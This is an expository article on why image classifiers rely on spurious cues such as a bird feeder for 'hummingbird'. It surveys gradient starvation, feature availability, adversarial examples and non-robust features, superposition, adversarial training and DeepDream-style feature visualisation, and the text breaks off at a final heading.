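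### Gradient starvation

A cue that the network learns early can also prevent it from learning other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed in a simplified model that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Training favors such cues because the loss makes the network learn less from images it already classifies confidently and correctly. With two classes, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct label. This difference is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once a feeder alone raises the probability of "hummingbird" to 99%, the difference falls to 0.01, and the image has a fiftieth of its original influence. The network then learns very little from the image, even if it also shows a clear beak.

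Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined this formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features that overlap in the training examples, in a two-class network wide enough to behave almost linearly. They also demonstrated it with points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they moved the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

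Their proposed remedy, "spectral decoupling", penalises large logits to keep the network from becoming too confident from one feature. They tested it on coloured digits, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, close to the 10% expected from classifying by colour alone. This suggests that both had learned the colour, but the network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned the shapes.

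This test is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the training labels better, so any accurate learner would have used it. The researchers also used test images to choose the training settings.

A more recent proof does not treat the network as nearly linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) considers a task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ (the core feature), so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the cue, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and that the cue then suppresses the core feature. If exceptions are rare enough, the network classifies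 almost every example by the cue, even after training on as much data as it would need to learn the core feature if the cue were absent. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the core feature, but in separate neurons, and it kept the cue as well.

### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is one of several properties that make a feature easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups these properties under the term "availability", how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. The paper contrasts this with "predictivity", the share of training labels that a feature predicts correctly on its own.

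In one study, researchers generated data from a core feature and a cue that they could vary independently. They made the cue more available to the network by multiplying its size, and in other tests they made the core feature harder to recover by passing it through random network layers. They then measured "shortcut bias", which is how much more a network relies on the cue than the statistically best classifier would. That classifier is the baseline because some reliance on a correlated cue can be justified.

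The core feature was 90% predictive. When a cue was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even if the cue was less predictive. In tests with a cue that was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, the bias toward the cue increased with the number of layers. In a separate test, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than purely linear ones.

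Size had a similar effect in pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and a ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a standard set of photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the opposite background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or made the background grey.

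A feeder has several of these properties because it is often large, brightly coloured and similar from one photograph to the next. Availability is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' results on planted patterns, where networks needed the fewest examples to learn the patterns that changed the image most.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a very wide two-layer network. Each feature has a size a and a number μ that rises with its predictivity. If the cue is larger than the core feature, the network is more sensitive to the cue whenever its a · μ is also greater. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to an 85% cue than to a 90% core feature once the cue is about 1.24 times as large. A linear network shows no such bias. The derivation assumes very little variation within each class and approximates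 the network's nonlinear part, so the exact threshold probably won't hold in real networks.

### Texture as an available feature

Hermann and colleagues suggest that availability may also explain why image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues merged the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. People mostly identified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Texture repeats across many pixels and may be easier to learn than an outline, although an object's own texture is not a spurious cue.

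Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the merged images covered the background as well as the object, and that it included colours and bits of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs, rather than making two features compete, and measured the loss of accuracy. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while twenty volunteers kept 76%.

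They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. But the smoothing removed only part of the texture. In their measurements, a very similar setting left about half of it in place, so the 80% doesn't show how a network would perform with no texture. The experiments also test different things, since a network may classify by texture when it conflicts with shape and still not need texture when the two agree.

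### The kernel account

A recent analysis explains availability through the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for every pair of images, how much training on one changes the classifier's output for the other. If a step of gradient descent raises the hummingbird score for a photo of a hummingbird at a feeder, the same weight change also raises that score for similar images.

These effects combine into patterns across the whole training set, called eigenfunctions. One pattern might be "high for all images with a feeder, low for the rest". Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, that measures how strongly its images reinforce one another. In the simplest case, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The classifier therefore learns a pattern ten times as fast if its eigenvalue is ten times as large.

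*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applied this to linear networks and data that form clusters, such as birds on water and birds on land. The patterns for large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network quickly learns a cue that most training images share.

Lim and colleagues also calculated how much influence a cluster retains once training has finished, for a network trained with squared error. If the clusters point in unrelated directions, the weight for cluster k has the size

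π_k · ‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k · ‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and V the average variance within clusters. Take centres at distance 1, and compare a cluster with 45% of the images to one with 5%. If V is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of 6.5. If V is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, and the larger cluster has almost no advantage. Varied images therefore increase the influence of a common cue, an effect that disappears under Hermann and colleagues' assumption of little variation.

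The researchers then tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They used the kernel to measure how easily the network could learn the true labels and a set of "shortcut labels", and found that the shortcut labels were easier to learn. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's predictions, so the result partly confirms what they already knew about those predictions. A test with handwritten digits avoids this problem. In that test, the kernel measure rose as the researchers enlarged a patch in the corner from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

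Lim and colleagues also note that their theory covers only linear networks and idealised clusters, and that their result about learning speed assumes infinitely wide networks. They add that a more distant cluster centre raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so a cue that the network learns quickly may not dominate later. Their measure can also miss a cue when a stronger one is present.

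### Is the dataset or the learning procedure at fault?

One view is that networks learn spurious cues because the training data favor them. Nagarajan and colleagues found partial support for this in simple linear tasks, where models did not rely on the cue when the data had neither a geometric nor a statistical skew.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this weight to the learning procedure. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a core feature that always matched the label, a cue ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. The core feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly, yet the trained classifier scored below 40% when the researchers reversed the cue's correlation with the label. It had used the cue for most training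 examples and memorised the noise in those where the cue was wrong.

One paper traces the weight given to such cues to training's tendency to maximize the margin, which is how far examples lie from the decision boundary. Because the cue is large in magnitude, the classifier can use it with only a small weight, then use noise in the inputs to fit the examples where the cue is wrong. The paper proves that a classifier with exactly the same margin on every example would use only the core feature, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. It therefore introduces loss functions that discourage very large margins, and these reduced reliance on cues in several image and language tasks.

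Equal margins do not always fix the problem, though. In the worked example, requiring scores of exactly +1 and −1 gives the same weights as before, and the cue alone still scores +0.6. Adding negative examples that contain only the cue does correct this. Lim and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory that strong control of margins leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, and that common cues can still distort that boundary.

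Experiments that change the learning procedure but keep the dataset also suggest that the procedure contributes to the problem. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA to distinguish blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the worst-performing group. A version of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on that group to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy by three points, so the information about hair was evidently in the data. In Burgert and colleagues' test with the 6 × 6 grid, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, while a conventionally trained one kept 28%. However, modern training includes random alterations to the images, so it also changes the data.

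Smaller training choices also affect how much weight a cue gets. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that using fewer images per training step reduced reliance on colour in a coloured-digit task, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Yang and colleagues found that noise instead reduced reliance on rare planted patterns. The results probably differ because noise obscures whichever feature is more delicate, which may be the digit's shape in the first case and the planted pattern in the second. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), networks can perform worse on some groups because those groups are harder to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

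The two sides mostly study different situations. The experiments cited as evidence that the learning procedure is at fault generally include some counterexamples, such as blond men or digits in the "wrong" colour, and examine why training makes poor use of them. If every training image with a feeder also contains a hummingbird, there are no counterexamples. The learning procedure still determines how much weight the feeder gets, but no training image can show that the weight is too high.

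### Do networks rely on only a few features?

Networks may generally give most of their weight to a small subset of the available features, but researchers have measured this directly only where they built the features themselves. Shah and colleagues could shuffle each feature because they had defined it, and Puli and colleagues could read the weights of a linear classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, Hermann and colleagues measured excessive reliance on the background, but they compared only two features, the background and the bird.

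For ImageNet the claim is an inference, since nobody has a complete list of the features in its photographs. The small pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues found give it some support, but a few pixels can contain several features and one feature can cover many pixels. Other results suggest otherwise. The networks that Jiang and colleagues tested could reach the same answer from several sets of patches, and Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed from the images. Still, a network can use many features and give one of them enough weight to cause a false positive, as the invented hummingbird classifier did with the feeder.

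## Are adversarial examples built from the same cues?

A classifier can mislabel a photograph of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". An attacker can cause the same error deliberately by changing the pixels of another photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Both errors can arise from patterns that predict the label in training images. But some of these invisible changes don't depend on such patterns, and the standard defence against adversarial examples can make a network rely more on backgrounds.

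### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely visible changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and named the altered images adversarial examples. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the classifier f output l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, for example, labelled a random selection of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise was far less harmful. Classifiers still got about half of handwritten digits right when noise made them hardly readable, but got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong.

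To find such a change, an attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Unlike training, an attack leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value. It then moves every value in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label, or that lowers the loss for a wrong label of the attacker's choice. The simplest version comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

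η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and η the change to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every pixel value changes by the same small amount, ε. Many later experiments use projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and pulls the image back within the permitted range after each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by linearity. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the average size of a weight is m, then moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε · m · n. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly.

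In an invented example, a linear classifier for "hummingbird" reads 3,072 values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. It gives a picture of a frog a score of −1.5, or an 18% probability of "hummingbird". An attacker moves each value by 2/255, or about 0.008, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds less than 0.001 to the score, but together they add 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.0078 = 2.4. The score becomes 0.9, and the probability rises to 71%. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the moves would cancel out and the score would typically change by only about 0.04.

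A real linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, behaved in the same way. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after an attack that Goodfellow and colleagues say leaves digits easy for people to read. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. With ε at 0.007, their method made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

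Linearity explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not which patterns the weights respond to. Earlier results from Szegedy and colleagues hinted that the data matter. Adversarial digits made for one network caused a smaller network to make errors in 20.3% of cases, although stronger random noise caused none. Adversarial examples also caused errors in networks trained on entirely separate images.

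### Useful patterns that people can't see

Different networks may learn the same invisible patterns because those patterns help them classify images, which could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using a set of definitions and an experiment.

In a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, where E stands for the average over all images:

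E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ of small changes:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its original usefulness minus the largest shift the attack can cause. A feature with a usefulness of 0.8 that an attack can shift by 0.3 keeps 0.5 and is robust. One with a usefulness of 0.4 that an attack can shift by 0.6 falls to −0.2, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

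The experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer with that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. A slightly altered dog, for instance, now carries the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person.
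5. Test the new network on normal images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each image got a random target. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so that all dogs might become "cats". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version with a few broad classes, and measured these accuracies on normal test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
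|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. With fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible animals would call normal dogs "cats" and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, more than four times chance, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in normal photographs.

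The researchers also generated images that matched the originals only in the features used by an adversarially robust model. They started each one from an unrelated picture so that any other features would carry no information about the label. A network trained on these images, without seeing any attacks, was fairly resistant to attacks on normal test images. Its training method was standard, so the improvement came from the data.

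Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### What the replies changed

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in 2019, several with new experiments. In one of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on only these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In Wallace's view, the wrong labels contain information about the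 first network, and the second network uses it to partly reconstruct the first.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that the second network copies features from the first, but say this is their own hypothesis, since copying useless features would not help on normal images. They give an example with a visible cue. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this mistake learns that green means "frog", which is often right on the test set. The two sides hardly disagree on this point, and the same experiment can evidently transfer visible cues as well as invisible patterns.

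Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target version, where chance is 10%. After training on the fixed-target version, it reached 6.8%. The random-target result therefore overstates what non-robust features can do alone, but the fixed-target result still holds.

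The most important correction came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which describes an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct answer. The attack succeeded against its target 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of the resulting images fooled a newly trained network in the same way. For a standard attack of the same strength, the figures were 99.9% and 82.5%. The new attack's perturbations carried almost nothing that helps a network classify normal photographs. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, a network trained on the new attack's images classified only 2.8% of normal test images correctly, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on the standard attack's images.

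Nakkiran also built a dataset without any fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. It had been robust after one pass through the data but lost that robustness while memorising the wrong labels.

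Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would still leave those that do come from useful features. They also cited Nakkiran's result as evidence against Wallace's reading. Nakkiran's labels came from a trained network too, so if such labels were enough to reconstruct a classifier, training on his images should have worked as well as training on the others.

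*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, they should also be enough to learn good general representations of images.

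### More features than neurons

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer with n neurons can represent more than n features if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. This works well when only a few features are present in any image, but activating one feature also slightly activates those that overlap with it.

An attacker can exploit the overlap by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with "hummingbird" by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.05 adds 0.005 per feature to the "hummingbird" reading, or 0.5 in total. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

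In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether networks are easier to attack when they store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. As they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from attacked inputs with the correct answers, reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could break the ResNet's activity down into a few features at a time. The activity of adversarially robust versions was easier to break down. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as normal images did. Gorton and Lewis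 couldn't vary superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they can't say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to doing so. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes, so the classes' representations overlap. The attacks that gradient descent found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the overlaps disappeared and the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

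Results from the same task suggest that attacks transfer because networks arrange their features similarly. Only 5% of attacks worked on another network when the inputs were unrelated and each network arranged its features differently. This rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into vision transformers. In one example, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between these classes. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer held two numbers and 0.16 when it held ten. However, the network with the stronger correlation was a poor classifier, labelling only 58.7% of normal images correctly,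 compared with 89.3% for the wider network.

Stevinson and colleagues saw a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, which made the network use fewer independent directions. Yang and colleagues had found that weight decay reduces reliance on rare planted cues, so increasing it might reduce that reliance but make the network more vulnerable to attacks. In this test, however, Stevinson and colleagues measured the structure of the attacks, not how often the attacks succeeded.

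Superposition is compatible with useful non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from perturbations because they contain mixtures of useful features that happen to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Superposition is a less natural explanation for the feeder, because the network learned that link from the training images rather than through an accidental overlap.

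### Where the two kinds of feature differ

A bird feeder and an invisible pattern (a non-robust feature) can both predict the label "bird" in training images and in a test set from the same source. The main difference is that a photo of a feeder with no bird is enough to break the feeder's link with the label, whereas breaking that link for a non-robust feature usually takes a calculated change to the pixels.

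Non-robust features that people can't see are also not necessarily spurious, since some may respond to part of the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small, highly predictive details such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Others may be faint versions of ordinary cues. In Nakkiran's example, an attack that follows the gradient to get a dog classified as a plane would plausibly make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. That attack and a false positive caused by blue sky would use the same cue at different strengths.

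However, a feature that detects whole feeders would probably count as robust under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because a tiny change to the pixels can't add or remove a large red object. Defences against tiny changes therefore shouldn't reduce a network's reliance on that feature, and may increase it.

### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training works well against the kinds of attack used in the training, but it has a less desirable effect on how classifiers use visible cues. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced a network's error rate on adversarially altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

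At the CVPR conference in 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, presented a test of how much networks depend on objects and on backgrounds. They had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into ten classes such as "bird" and "ship". They then added random noise either to the object or to the background, and measured accuracy in each case, a_fg and a_bg. With ā as the average of the two, they defined relative foreground sensitivity as

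RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. A network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33.

All the networks classified more than 90% of clean images correctly, but adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores for relative foreground sensitivity, well below those of standard ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey. Heat maps for some bird pictures highlighted branches and bird feeders. The strength of the attacks used in training made little difference to the sensitivity scores.

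Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi offer an explanation in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, presented at the NeurIPS conference the same year. They analysed a linear model with core features and correlated cues. If the model uses only core features, an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed perturbation on them, but if it also uses cues, the attacker has to spread the perturbation across both.

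In a simplified case, a core feature and a cue always have the same value, so a model can give the core feature a weight of 1 or give each of them 0.5. If an attack's total change (the square root of the summed squares) is limited to ε, the first model's score can shift by ε and the second's by only about 0.71ε. If the change to each input is limited to ε instead, both scores can shift by ε, so using the cue brings no advantage. But if the cue is three times the size of the core feature, a model that uses only the cue needs a weight of just 1/3, and its score can shift by only ε/3 under this second limit. This matches the theory's prediction that training against per-pixel attacks increases reliance on cues only when they are larger in scale than the core features.

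The researchers compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from a random class. Ten of the networks had been trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image, and nine of these lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than standard networks did. The other ten had been trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and five of these lost more. The largest loss the researchers reported was 18.9% of the original accuracy, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50. On the Waterbirds photographs, the difference in accuracy between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than for standard networks in all ten of the total-change group and six of the per-pixel group. These tests measure lost accuracy, so they show greater reliance on backgrounds but not how often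 a background alone would trigger a label.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that a spurious correlation can protect a network against adversarial attacks. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green, and kept the same pattern in the test set. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The tint is artificial, and it would presumably lower accuracy if the colours were reversed in the test set.

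These results are hard to explain with a single common cause. Making a network robust increased its reliance on spurious cues, and adding a cue made the network harder to attack. If reliance on spurious cues were the general source of adversarial vulnerability, both effects should have gone the other way. Both errors do require training that rewards whatever predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to the object. Adversarial examples can also come from memorised label errors or from overlapping features, and a harmful cue requires neither.

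### Patches and pasted objects

Some attacks are easy to see. In 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, an image that an attacker can print and place in a scene to make a classifier output a chosen class. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the picture. To make the patch work in many scenes, the attacker uses gradients to optimise it over many photographs, positions and sizes.

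In 2022, Casper and colleagues brought such attacks closer to natural cues by using an image generator to produce perturbations made of recognisable features instead of pixel noise. From these features, a person can guess which real objects the network associates with a class. The researchers tested such guesses by pasting a photograph of an ordinary object into another picture and checking whether the classifier switched to the predicted wrong label.

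A successful paste of this kind is both an adversarial example and a false positive from a visible cue. The attacker chose the input to cause an error, but the error comes from an object that could appear in an unaltered photograph. As with the bee on the feeder, the cue has to outweigh an object that is still in plain view. However, a patch may succeed because it contains core features of the target class, in which case the error doesn't reveal a spurious cue. A pasted object also has unnatural edges and lighting. An unaltered photograph that contains the cue but no object of the target class avoids both problems.

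## What does DeepDream reveal about a classifier's cues?

Pasting an object into a photograph can test whether a classifier uses it as a cue, but someone has to suspect the cue first. Feature visualisation is one way to find cues to test. It optimises an image to activate a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible, so objects that appear in the image are probably things the network responds to.

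In the best-known example, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the class "dumbbell" and published them that June in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. The dumbbells in the images had muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the training images may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The post gives no count of training images to support this guess. A cue also doesn't need to be that common. For example, only about 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures show all or part of a feeder.

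The post also doesn't report how the network labels a photograph of an arm without a dumbbell, which would test whether the cue is harmful. The optimised images suggest that an arm raises the score for "dumbbell", but the increase could be too small to produce the label by itself.

### How the optimisation works

The method behind the dumbbell images is called activation maximisation. It works much like an adversarial attack, except that the result doesn't have to stay close to an original photograph:

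1. Choose a target, such as the logit of a class or the activation of one neuron, and start from random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the target with respect to every pixel value.
3. Change each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the target.
4. Repeat, usually hundreds or thousands of times, with some constraint that keeps the image from turning into noise.

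Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and its name. For a unit with activation h(x), they looked for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel values and ρ is a fixed size. Without this limit, the optimisation could raise many activations just by increasing the contrast. The networks were small and had learned without labels, from handwritten digits or from patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern.

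Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty, or regulariser:

I* = arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the logit because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. When they used the probability instead, the images were less clear.

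### Why the arm is only a suspect

The invented hummingbird classifier shows how much an optimised image leaves open. Suppose each of its features can appear at any strength a_j, and the penalty applies directly to those strengths. The optimisation then maximises Σ w_j·a_j − λ Σ a_j², and the best strength for each feature is

a_j = w_j / 2λ

Every feature with a positive weight therefore appears in proportion to its weight. The image for "hummingbird" would show a red plastic feeder most prominently (weight 4), followed by a beak (3) and iridescent feathers (2). The image for "bee" would show a striped, furry body (2) and a fainter feeder (1).

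Both images contain a feeder, but it is a harmful cue only for "hummingbird", since the classifier gives a feeder alone just a 4.5% probability of being a "bee". If the optimisation maximised the probability of "bee", the feeder would disappear from the "bee" image, because it helps "hummingbird" more than "bee". The arm in the dumbbell images could be a harmful cue, like the feeder for "hummingbird", or a harmless one, like the feeder for "bee".

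In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, a 2025 text on explainability, images optimised for "llama" show diamond-shaped metal fences, which are common in photographs of llamas. Repeated runs gave somewhat different images even with the same starting noise and random seed, so a single image could miss a cue that another would show. The text recommends comparing several runs.

### DeepDream in the narrow sense

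People often use "DeepDream" for any image of this kind, but in the narrow sense the name refers to a variant that starts from a photograph and has no target class. The user picks a layer, and the optimisation strengthens whatever that layer already detects in the photograph.

Google released the code a few weeks later. According to notebook.community's copy of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, it maximises the overall size of a layer's activations, which amounts to maximising ½ Σ a_i², where a_i is the activation of unit i. The gradient with respect to the image x is

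Σ a_i · ∂a_i/∂x

so each unit's influence on the image is proportional to how active it already is. If a cloud slightly activates a bird detector, the first step makes the cloud a little more like a bird. That activates the detector more strongly, which gives it more influence on the next step.

The code also uses two tricks that make the images clearer. The first, jitter, shifts the image by a random distance before each gradient calculation and shifts it back afterwards. As a result, patterns that activate the network in any position grow more than patterns that do so only when they line up exactly with the pixel grid.

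The second trick is to repeat the process at several scales, called octaves. A unit responds to a region of fixed size in pixels, so on a shrunken copy of the photograph it can produce patterns that cover more of the scene. The default settings in a copy on GitHub use ten steps at each of four sizes, starting at about 36% of the full width, with each size 1.4 times the last. Working from small to large adds broad shapes first and fine detail later.

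DeepDream mostly added strokes and simple ornaments when it amplified lower layers, and whole objects when it amplified higher ones. It turned clouds into animals because the network had been trained mostly on pictures of animals. Mordvintsev attributed the many dog faces to ImageNet's 120 dog-breed classes in an interview with Bailey (*DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, 2019). A network trained on photographs of places produced buildings and landscapes instead.

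DeepDream pictures show which features a network has learned, but they don't show much about which class a feature supports, because the objective doesn't include a class. Some pictures hint that the network associates objects with their surroundings. Mordvintsev and colleagues noticed that birds and insects tended to appear in pictures of leaves, and towers along horizons. This might be because those things occur together in training photographs, or only because a leaf has an outline like a wing. Their post doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

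### Why a standard network produces noise

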